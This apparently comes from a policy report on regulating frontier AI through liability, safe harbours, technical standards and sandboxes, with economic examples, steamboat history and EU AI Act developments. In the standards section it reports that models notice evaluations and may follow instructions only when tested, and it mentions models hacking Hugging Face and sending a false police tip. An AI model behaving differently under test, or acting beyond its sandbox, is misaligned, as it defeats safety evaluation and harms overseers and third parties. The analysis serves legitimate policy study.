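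The biggest problem with liability is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a company treats any liability greater than its assets as if the liability were equal to its assets. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is only $10 million a year, because it can lose at most $10 billion.

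Now suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and halves the risk. It is worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the company, so the company will not buy it. The company would need at least $200 billion at stake for the precaution to pay for itself.

A negligence rule works somewhat better here if the court counts the precaution as part of reasonable care. A company that takes the precaution then avoids all liability and saves the full $10 million, so the precaution is worthwhile with only $100 billion at stake. The legislature therefore faces an awkward choice, because strict liability works when the court knows less but requires the company to have more assets.

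Some frontier developers are worth much more than $200 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, is worth trillions. Much of that value is expected future profit, which might vanish after a disaster before it could compensate victims, but the fear of losing it would still deter the owners. The problem is worse for small developers, for companies that put their riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and for harm so great that no working court would remain to award damages.

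Companies can also escape paying because victims cannot identify them. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written email may never learn which model wrote it. Shavell's remedy is to multiply the damages when a company loses in court. If only one victim in five can trace the source, each successful claimant would receive five times their losses. This can work for fraud, but it does not help with the $1 trillion disaster, because the company has already run out of money.

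Lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, which the National Academy of Engineering published in 1994, therefore favours lawsuits for very unlikely events. But it also favours regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and an AI catastrophe could meet both descriptions. In the example, the companies' inability to pay matters more. An agency that cost $100 million a year would be worth the money if it enforced a precaution that prevented $500 million of expected harm. Lawsuits are also expensive. According to Shavell, they cost at least a dollar to run for every dollar a victim receives.

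The best arrangement therefore depends on the hazard. In Shavell's model, liability alone is best if companies can always pay and victims always sue. If companies have very little to lose, regulation alone does as well as the two together. Between these cases, using both is best. The regulator should then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. A government with an immature test could use this to justify a modest early standard, as long as companies still had to pay for harm.

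### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the fullest case for relying on liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI by treating both as abnormally dangerous activities. He argues that developers are best placed to find precautions, and that under this rule lawmakers do not have to specify them in advance.

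Weil accepts that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so he proposes charging for the risk earlier. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that did not happen. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

In the example, the company never pays for $990 billion of the possible $1 trillion in harm. At a 0.1 per cent chance, it can ignore $990 million a year of expected harm. Suppose it also has a 10 per cent yearly chance of a smaller accident, in which its model disables a hospital's computers and does $20 million of damage. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion for that accident would add the same $990 million a year to the company's expected costs. If a $100 million precaution halves the chance of both accidents, it now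 saves the company about $500 million, so the company buys it.

The method works only if near misses are fairly common. If the hospital accident had a 1 per cent yearly chance, the punitive damages would have to be $99 billion, which the company does not have. The precaution must also reduce both risks. If it prevented only the catastrophe, it would still be worth just $5 million to the company. Weil would adjust the award for how closely the two harms are linked, but a jury would then have to estimate both that link and the chance of the catastrophe, and regulators lack those numbers too.

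American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 495 times the compensation. The court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature might have to fine companies instead.

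Some near misses have no victim who would sue. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police did almost no damage, so nobody has much of a claim. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked, would be a more plausible claimant, but a company with a business relationship to protect may prefer to settle quietly.

Weil would also make developers carry insurance, because few would buy enough voluntarily. If a company with $10 billion insured itself against $1 trillion of harm, 99 per cent of the premium would cover losses it would never otherwise have to pay. A law could require it to buy the cover, at a fair premium of about $1 billion a year. An insurer that could verify that the $100 million precaution was in place would halve the premium, which would give the company a reason to take the precaution.

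Shavell finds, however, that insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see what the company does, because the insurer pays for accidents. An AI insurer would therefore need much of the same information as a regulator, which is another reason to start with disclosure.

No one can buy $1 trillion of insurance cover either. In the example, $190 billion of cover, added to the company's own assets, would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile. America's nuclear industry has operated since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, which Kierans and colleagues describe as capping liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. That maximum is now about $16 billion. The same amount of AI cover would raise the precaution's value to the company from $5 million to $13 million, still far below its cost.

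### Whether courts should go first

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) replies that judges and state governments lack the expertise to supervise AI through lawsuits. It predicts that a single pivotal ruling would shape the technology in ways the judge did not intend, and that differing state laws would burden small developers most. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer.

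The concern about courts' expertise is strong for negligence, where a court must decide what a careful developer would have done. It is weaker for strict liability, though even there the court must decide what caused the harm. Differences between states have not stopped makers of cars and medicines from selling nationwide, despite the expense of operating under 50 sets of accident law.

Some proposals would reduce what a victim must prove. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill under which a developer would pay for injuries to people who were not using its model, if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally. A court would assume that the AI had whatever state of mind the law required, unless the developer proved otherwise. The court would therefore not have to examine how the model works. But the comparison with a human is much less useful if a model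 causes harm in a way that no human could.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argues that technical standards should come before new liability laws. He says it makes sense to hold a carmaker liable for bad brakes because detailed federal rules define a good brake, but nobody can yet write equivalent rules for an AI model. He fears that without such rules, courts would treat any misuse of a model as the developer's fault.

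Carmakers' liability is older than those rules. In 1916, New York's highest court held Buick liable for a wooden wheel that collapsed, because Buick could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel. The first federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968. Courts can therefore impose liability before a standard exists when the carelessness is easy to recognise. A jury could recognise it in a developer that connected a hacking test to the live internet by mistake, but would find it harder to decide how many tests for biological weapons knowledge are enough.

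Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects mainly to liability for what customers do. He compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose providers are not liable when someone uses them to commit fraud. He adds that people can use intelligence for almost anything, so it is hard to say which misuse a developer could not have foreseen. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company, which may not be the most culpable, and most lawsuits end in dismissal or a settlement that gives other courts no guidance.

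The comparison with electricity fits open-weight models better than models that developers run on their own servers. A power company cannot tell a fraudster's computer from anyone else's, but a developer that hosts its own model can watch for illicit requests and refuse them. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards that governance should encourage. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear operators, which remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate. A developer that has released a model's weights for download cannot monitor how the model is used, so it would find it harder to avoid paying damages under either negligence or strict liability.

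Ball thinks a company probably should face liability if its model, without a customer's help, escapes a test environment and starts defrauding people. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face was close to that case.

### Protection before the standard is ready

Ball proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers who meet a safety standard from some liability for customers' misuse of their models. A government commission would license private bodies to write the standards and check developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that passed could not face accident claims over other people's misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A Californian bill, SB 813, proposed similar protection in 2025.

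The obvious danger is that the protection starts before the standard is any good. For example, a company with $10 billion in assets might face two separate hazards. One is a 10 per cent yearly chance that fraudsters use its model to steal $1 billion. The other is the earlier 0.1 per cent chance of $1 trillion of harm, this time through misuse. For either hazard, a weak certificate costs $5 million and reduces the risk by a tenth. A strong certificate halves the risk and costs $20 million for fraud or $100 million for the catastrophe. In this example, liability is strict and victims always sue.

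| Hazard | No safe harbour | Weak standard | Strong standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Company takes the strong precaution; society's cost is $70 million | Company takes the weak certificate; $95 million | Company takes the strong certificate; $70 million |
| Catastrophe | Company does nothing; $1 billion | Company takes the weak certificate; $905 million | Company declines to join; $1 billion |

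The cost to society is the price of the precaution plus the expected harm that remains. For fraud, a premature safe harbour raises that cost. Liability would have led the company to spend $20 million to halve the risk, but the safe harbour lets it spend $5 million on a certificate and ignore the remaining risk.

The catastrophe gives the opposite result. The company expects to lose only $10 million to lawsuits, so on its own it does nothing. It will pay $5 million to meet a weak standard that removes this liability, and even that standard prevents $100 million of expected harm. But it will not pay $100 million for the strong certificate to escape a $10 million liability. A voluntary safe harbour cannot persuade a company to spend more than the protection is worth to the company, so for the largest harms, a strong standard would have to be compulsory.

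Competition between certifiers could favour weak standards. Ball expects the commission to prevent this by revoking the licence of a negligent certifier, which would remove the protection from every company it had certified. That threat becomes harder to carry out as more of the industry relies on one certifier. A premature safe harbour would also end some lawsuits before the developer had to hand over its records, so the people improving the standard would have less evidence.

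The protection from liability can be partial. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) studies companies that avoid useful activities because courts make mistakes. It finds that meeting a safety standard should sometimes replace liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Ball suggests that protection could stop above a set amount of harm, such as $500 million, or become a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could challenge. A presumption suits a new standard better than immunity because a court can set the presumption aside if the standard missed the hazard.

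### Steamboat boilers

The United States tried liability before detailed standards in the early days of steamboats, whose boilers sometimes burst and scalded or drowned passengers. John G. Burke tells the story in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). In 1830, the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, began investigating the cause of the explosions, and the Treasury paid for its experiments.

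One popular theory was that hydrogen formed inside overheated boilers and exploded. The Institute's researchers built a small boiler with glass windows, overheated it and injected water, but found no hydrogen. They also showed that a steady rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently, and that common safety devices were unreliable. In 1836, they sent Congress their results and a draft law that included regular inspections.

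Congress passed a law in 1838, a few months after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed about 150 people at Cincinnati. The law treated a burst boiler as evidence of negligence, which shifted the burden of proof from the victim to the owner. A captain or engineer whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for up to ten years. The law also required boiler inspections every six months, but it did not say how to test a boiler or what made one safe.

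The presumption helped some victims. In 1853, the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold a claim by a man injured when a boiler flue burst on the steamboat *New World*. But in 1838 most states did not let a family sue over a death, so an owner could owe more for injuring a passenger than for killing one. Many of those who died were also travelling far from home, and an explosion could destroy the evidence along with the boat.

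Steamboat explosions continued to kill people. A Patent Office report counted 233 explosions and 2,563 deaths between 1816 and 1848, and hundreds more people died in the next few years. In 1852, Congress passed a law with technical requirements. It limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required each boiler to be tested yearly at one and a half times its working pressure. It also specified safety valves, required engineers and pilots to have licences, and created a federal inspection service.

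Deaths from explosions then fell steeply, though not to zero. The *Sultana* exploded in 1865, two weeks after inspectors had approved its boilers, and more than 1,100 people died. It was carrying more than five times its legal number of passengers.

People who want standards first often find the case useful, but it is not a clean test of liability because the 1838 law mixed weak inspection with liability that did not cover most deaths. Congress did not choose that law out of ignorance, since it already had the Institute's experiments and draft law. The case does undermine the hope that liability will produce the knowledge for a later standard. Much of that knowledge came from publicly funded experiments done before the liability law existed, and another 14 years of lawsuits did not lead boat owners to adopt adequate precautions on their own.

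### Where the law stands

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the AI Act. The directive would have given victims easier access to evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

The EU did keep a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Technical standards can therefore make a later claim easier to win.

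The directive has a large gap for hazards that nobody yet understands. A company can avoid paying by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. The directive also covers only individuals, and only for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. If a model hacked a company's servers, the company would have to rely on other law.

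American courts are applying older rules. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design but did not decide whether the companies were at fault. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish what a careful chatbot company should have done.

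Also in May 2025, OpenAI won a case in Georgia brought by the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. The judge rejected the claim for several reasons, including that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. The ruling supports Ball's view that negligence is hard to apply without a standard, although here the lack of one protected the developer.

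The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for states to adopt. The bill would classify every frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Developers, distributors and deployers that had helped cause the harm would share liability, and a victim could collect full damages from any of them.

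Courts would decide whether a model was defective under existing product law, but the bill lists factors they should consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer protected the weights, and how independent the testers were. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. These provisions give judges criteria and evidence to use before an official standard exists, but they do not specify how much testing is enough.

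The bill takes the opposite approach to Ball's on safe harbours. Complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim, which avoids the danger of protecting developers too early but also gives them less certainty. The bill would be hardest on developers that release their models' weights, because they would remain liable for what an altered model did if they should have known that people would strip out its safeguards.

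The Future of Life Institute bill does not require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Sharing liability along the supply chain helps a victim only if a company in the chain can pay. If the company that caused the harm goes bankrupt and the others are small, the victim has to compete with that company's other creditors and may collect very little.

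## Technical standards first

Disclosure and liability both leave open how much testing is enough. A standards-first approach settles this in advance, so developers know what to do and inspectors know what to check. But for most frontier AI hazards, nobody knows enough yet to write the standard. The European Union has also found that writing standards takes years, even for AI systems that people understand better.

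### What a usable standard contains

A safety standard needs a quantity to measure, a test method, a pass level and a way to check compliance. The American steamboat law of 1852 had all four. The table compares the law's four elements with what exists for one of the most serious frontier AI hazards.

| | Steamboat boiler, 1852 | Frontier model that might help a novice make a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
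| Quantity | Pressure | How much more a novice can do with the model than without it |
| Test method | Raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level | Question sets, or trials in which novices attempt harmless substitute tasks; no agreed version |
| Pass level | A boiler working at 110 pounds per square inch must hold 165 | None; each developer sets its own |
| Compliance check | Federal inspectors | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |

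The largest gap is in knowing where to set the pass level. Engineers in 1852 knew that too much pressure burst boilers, but nobody knows how many attacks would follow if a model made novices 20 per cent better at a laboratory task. Inspectors could also build a safety margin into the boiler test by making it harsher than ordinary use, but AI evaluators do not know what would make a test one and a half times as hard as real-world conditions.

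Test methods are further along, but committees have not finished standardising them. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists an international series on testing AI as still in development in July. None of the major standards it lists, finished or in draft, is devoted to dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons.

A good test can also stop working as models improve, because they may recognise that it is a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked AI models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were noticing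 tests more often.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10 per cent of the real situations that a test imitates, but follows them whenever it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will break its instructions in only 2 per cent of all tests and pass a standard with a 3 per cent limit. If its successor recognises 95 per cent of tests and is otherwise identical, the rate will fall to 0.5 per cent, and the successor will appear safer.

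Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but this can affect people outside the test, as when an exercise on live web pages led to the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Logs from real use avoid the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. However, the logs exist only after release, which is too late for a hazard like a biological weapon.

### Principles, rules and management-based rules

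A legislature that cannot set a pass level for a test can still impose a less specific requirement. A specific rule states what to do, such as running a named test and withholding any model that scores above 20. A principle states only a goal, such as keeping the risk that a model helps weapon makers acceptably low. A management-based rule requires a company to design and run its own risk process. The company must work out how its model could help a weapon maker, choose tests and limits, keep records and fix whatever goes wrong.

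An inspector can enforce a specific rule by checking a test score, but the rule may go out of date, and companies may do only the minimum to comply. A principle lasts longer, but companies cannot be sure what satisfies it, and officials have to argue each case. With a management-based rule, officials can easily check that a process exists, but not that it works well. California's SB 53 is largely management-based, because it requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

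### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that policymakers first require frontier developers to follow high-level principles, and that regulators and third parties closely oversee how they do so. They also recommend that governments urgently build their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as safety practices matured.

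Requirements could move from standards to rules at different speeds, and some could be rules from the start. Protecting a model's weights from theft is a plausible early rule, because banks and armies have long experience of guarding valuable data. Nobody has comparable experience of measuring whether a model is deceptive.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. All of this still looks right in late 2026. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is why the principles need close supervision.

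The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about regulators. Schuett and colleagues think that regulators, despite their limited expertise and access to information, are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. Judging is often easier than designing, but a regulator who cannot describe a good test will struggle to tell a developer that its test is bad, and may struggle even more to persuade a court.

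The remaining assumption is that frontier developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires. That is reasonable for companies with billions of dollars and large legal departments, but much less so for a small company that sells software for screening job applicants.

Supervising principles takes legal powers and staff. For example, under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and bring in outside experts. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover. When the Commission proposed a version of these changes, it estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would need the equivalent of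 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

The amended Act also allows specific rules to develop from supervision. A company under investigation can offer to take particular steps, and the AI Office can make that offer binding. It must publish the decision, including the company's name and the main terms. If one developer promised to let outsiders repeat its safety tests, others would learn what had satisfied the regulator. After several such cases, officials could use them to draft a general rule. However, the first company to settle might offer only minor steps, and the regulator might then find it hard to ask others for more.

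### When companies write their own tests

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese has made the main case for management-based rules. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), he and David Lazer argued that such rules work best when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and officials cannot easily measure the result. Under such rules, for example, a seafood processor must work out where contamination could enter its production line, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether it meets them.

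Coglianese and Colton Crum apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers. They compare management-based rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects other people only if somebody holds it, and they think such rules for AI would need constant human oversight.

Results are hard to measure, which is a strong reason to use such rules for frontier models. Variety among the companies regulated is a weaker reason, because only a few companies train these models and they use broadly similar methods. Variety is a better reason to use such rules for the hospitals, banks and schools that use AI.

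There is some evidence that making companies plan can change what they do. Lori Bennear (2007) studied more than 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in states that required plants to plan how to reduce pollution but not to carry out the plan. Plants subject to these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants. But a plant manager can see whether a plan is working by measuring the pounds of a chemical released, while an AI developer has no equivalent measure for most severe risks.

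One objection is that a company may write a test it knows it will pass, or a plan that nobody reads. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, federal rules required oil companies to write their own spill response plans. The regulator approved BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there. Three other oil companies' plans for the Gulf also mentioned walruses.

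A regulator can make it harder for developers to abuse tests they write themselves. It could require every developer to run one common test alongside its own, or have licensed private assessors repeat some of the work. It could also require a developer to register its tests and limits before training ends, so that it could not choose them to fit the results. These precautions require far less knowledge than setting a universal pass level, but somebody still has to review the developers' work closely enough to notice obvious errors.

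### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems are the largest attempt so far to regulate AI through technical standards. The rules, which are not aimed at frontier models, cover stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys.

The Act sets out broad requirements, for example on risk management and human oversight, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. It may use another method, but must then show that the method meets the requirements.

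The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint AI committee drafts each one, and national standards bodies comment and vote. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The legal presumption begins only once the standard is cited.

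In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. Under the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products a year later. By the autumn of 2025, none of the requested standards was ready.

CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they put unrelated new AI projects on hold and asked for small groups of experts already active in the work to finish the drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if national members had supported it at the comment stage. The committee would then deal with members' comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Several members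 of the AI committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed changing the deadline so that the rules would start only after the Commission had confirmed that companies had enough support to comply. Legislators replaced this conditional start with fixed dates.

| | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in 2026 |
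|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's confirmation, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's confirmation, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union published the new dates in its Official Journal. Parliament had approved its position on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, gave its approval on June 29. According to the law firm Cooley, the law was published on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the original rules for stand-alone systems would have begun. The law also gave governments an extra year to open regulatory sandboxes.

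### Why the conditional start disappeared

The law's explanation of the new dates cites late standards and late national authorities. Those delays are reasons to postpone the rules, but they don't explain why the new dates are fixed. The most likely reason is that companies wanted to know when the rules would start. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, pointed out that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would make its decision. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* also counts a clearer fixed date as a benefit for business.

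Legislators also had little time, because the old deadline would apply unless they agreed by August. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, they treated the new dates with "utmost priority". Fixed dates were easy to agree on, since the Council and the responsible parliamentary committees had both backed them by March 18, the committees by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the positions of different groups on when the rules should start. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for the fixed dates that became law. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start tied to the standards and official guidance, as did the EU's economic and social advisory committee. Telecoms companies wanted the rules to start a year after the standards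 were in place. This split would make sense if large companies mostly need a date to plan around and small ones need guidance on how to comply.

Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, listed it among its concerns, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory described the whole package as an attack on digital rights. The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". However, legislators later chose between two such options, a conditional start and a fixed date.

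The adopted dates are the latest that the Commission's proposal allowed, so the change ruled out only an earlier start. An earlier start was possible because the Commission could have counted its own guidelines as enough support. If it had done so on the day the law entered into force, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started in late January 2027, about ten months earlier than they now will.

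### What each design rewards

If a law takes effect only once its technical standards are ready, companies that want more time can have a reason to prolong the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half of the AI committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission's proposal limited the incentive to delay by setting final dates and allowing guidelines to replace standards.

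With a fixed date, companies on the standards committee can no longer delay compliance by arguing. If a standard is late, they must comply without it, so they have a reason to finish. But the original date of August 2026 was also fixed, and the standards were still late and legislators moved the date. A company that expects another postponement has less reason to prepare, and if many companies are unprepared, their lobbyists have a good argument for one.

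A government needs a substitute for missing standards if a fixed date is to be credible. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies do not deliver, and following these gives the same legal presumption as following a standard. The 2026 law requires the Commission to have support measures ready "in due time", but sets no date by which it must step in. A deadline for the substitute, perhaps nine months before the rules apply, would have made another postponement harder to justify.

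The delay will also have effects after the rules begin in December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the systems safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

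The EU's duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, began on schedule in August 2025, before harmonised standards were finished. Developers could use a voluntary code of practice to show that they complied, although following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. This is close to the approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend. It shows that a government can start regulating without finished standards, but not yet that doing so makes models safer, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

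### The standards in late 2026

One of the harmonised standards, EN 18286, is now in use. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop, document and maintain its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

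| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026 |
| Risk management | Draft EN 18228 | German comment period ended November 11, 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft EN 18229, in three parts | In development in July 2026 |
| Quality of data, and bias | Drafts EN 18284 and EN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
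| Cybersecurity | Draft EN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |

The committee finished EN 18286, a management-based standard, before the standards on data, bias and cybersecurity, which are harder to write without defining what counts as good enough. By July it had also finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but not the one on risk management.

The risk-management standard may arrive only three months before companies must comply. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May, and Germany opened it for public comment on September 11 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). EN 18286 took a little under a year to go from public comment to publication in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would be published there around the end of August 2027. That would also be too late for the Commission's conditional start to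 bring the rules forward, because the Commission would have had to confirm by June that support was ready.

Outsiders may find it hard to follow the work. The German standards body charges at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft. In response to a complaint that the public cannot see the AI committee's agendas or minutes, the European Ombudsman wrote that important transparency issues remained.

### The economics of agreeing early

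Early standards can be useful even when nobody knows the best design. During the Great Baltimore Fire of 1904, fire crews from other cities found that many of their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Any common size would have solved the problem. Economists call this kind of benefit a coordination gain because it comes from everyone making the same choice.

The fire led to a national standard, but most cities already had their own hydrants. A century later, a federal study found standard hydrants in only 18 of the 48 large American cities it surveyed. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that companies can stay with an old standard even if all of them would gain by switching together, because none can be sure the others will follow. This is a reason to agree early, before everyone has invested in something different, but it also means a bad early choice can last.

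The European Community chose a television standard too early. In 1986, it required satellite broadcasters to use a family of partly analogue formats called MAC, which was meant to lead to high-definition television. Sky avoided the requirement by using a kind of satellite that the rule did not cover. In 1990, an American company announced a fully digital system, and by 1993 Europe had abandoned its own high-definition format.

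Whether to standardise early depends largely on the cost of switching later. Suppose a common AI test would save developers and regulators 5 units a year, and in three years everyone will know which test is best. Adopting one now saves 15 units, but there is a 50 per cent chance of picking the wrong test. If replacing it would cost 20, the expected cost is 10 and adopting now is better. If replacing it would cost 40, the expected cost is 20 and waiting is better. Linking the test to a safe harbour would raise the cost of switching, because companies would fight to keep their protection.

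The example leaves out the main difference between a safety standard and a hydrant thread, which is that a wrong test does harm by passing dangerous models. Driving is equally safe on either side of the road as long as everyone uses the same side, but a bad test for biological risk doesn't protect people even if everyone agrees to use it.

Voluntary standards may be better suited to this early period than binding rules. Knut Blind and colleagues (2017) used survey data to study how efficiently German companies turned spending into innovation. In uncertain markets, formal standards were associated with higher efficiency and regulation with lower efficiency, while the pattern was reversed in more predictable markets. This suggests that early rules may hinder innovation more than early standards do, but the study did not measure whether they protect people less.

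For frontier AI, the best candidates for early standards are conventions that are useful because everyone shares them and that are easy to change later, such as the definition of an incident, the format of a log and the way developers report how many tests they ran. With these in place, a regulator could compare companies' results and start gathering the evidence it needs to set a pass level. In July 2026, the international AI standards committee's standard for the data in incident reports was still a draft.

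## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial in which a few companies try a product on real customers, with some of the usual rules relaxed or tailored. A regulator that does not yet know what to require can use one to see what happens. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first in 2016. By 2020 there were 73 for financial technology alone, in 57 countries, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020).

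Governments hope that sandboxes will help new products reach the market and help regulators learn what their general rules should require. There is some good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but very little that they improve rules, which is the benefit a government unsure of its AI standards would most want.

### The UK scheme, step by step

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* cover whether a product is within the agency's remit, genuinely new, good for consumers, ready to test and in need of the sandbox's support. A possible danger to consumers or the financial system counts against an applicant. These criteria help protect customers, but none of them covers how much the regulator would learn from the test. A regulator trying to learn about hazards might instead choose the products that worry it most.

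The FCA accepted 168 of the 578 sandbox applications it received up to the end of 2022, or 29 per cent. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, according to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). It has accepted just over 200 in almost ten years.

Companies in the sandbox are still regulated. Most start-ups receive a restricted authorisation, which lets them do regulated business only as far as the test plan allows. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the agency can also waive or modify one of its own rules, explain how a rule applies, or promise in writing not to discipline a company over the test. It cannot waive national or international law, and its promise does not limit the company's liability to customers.

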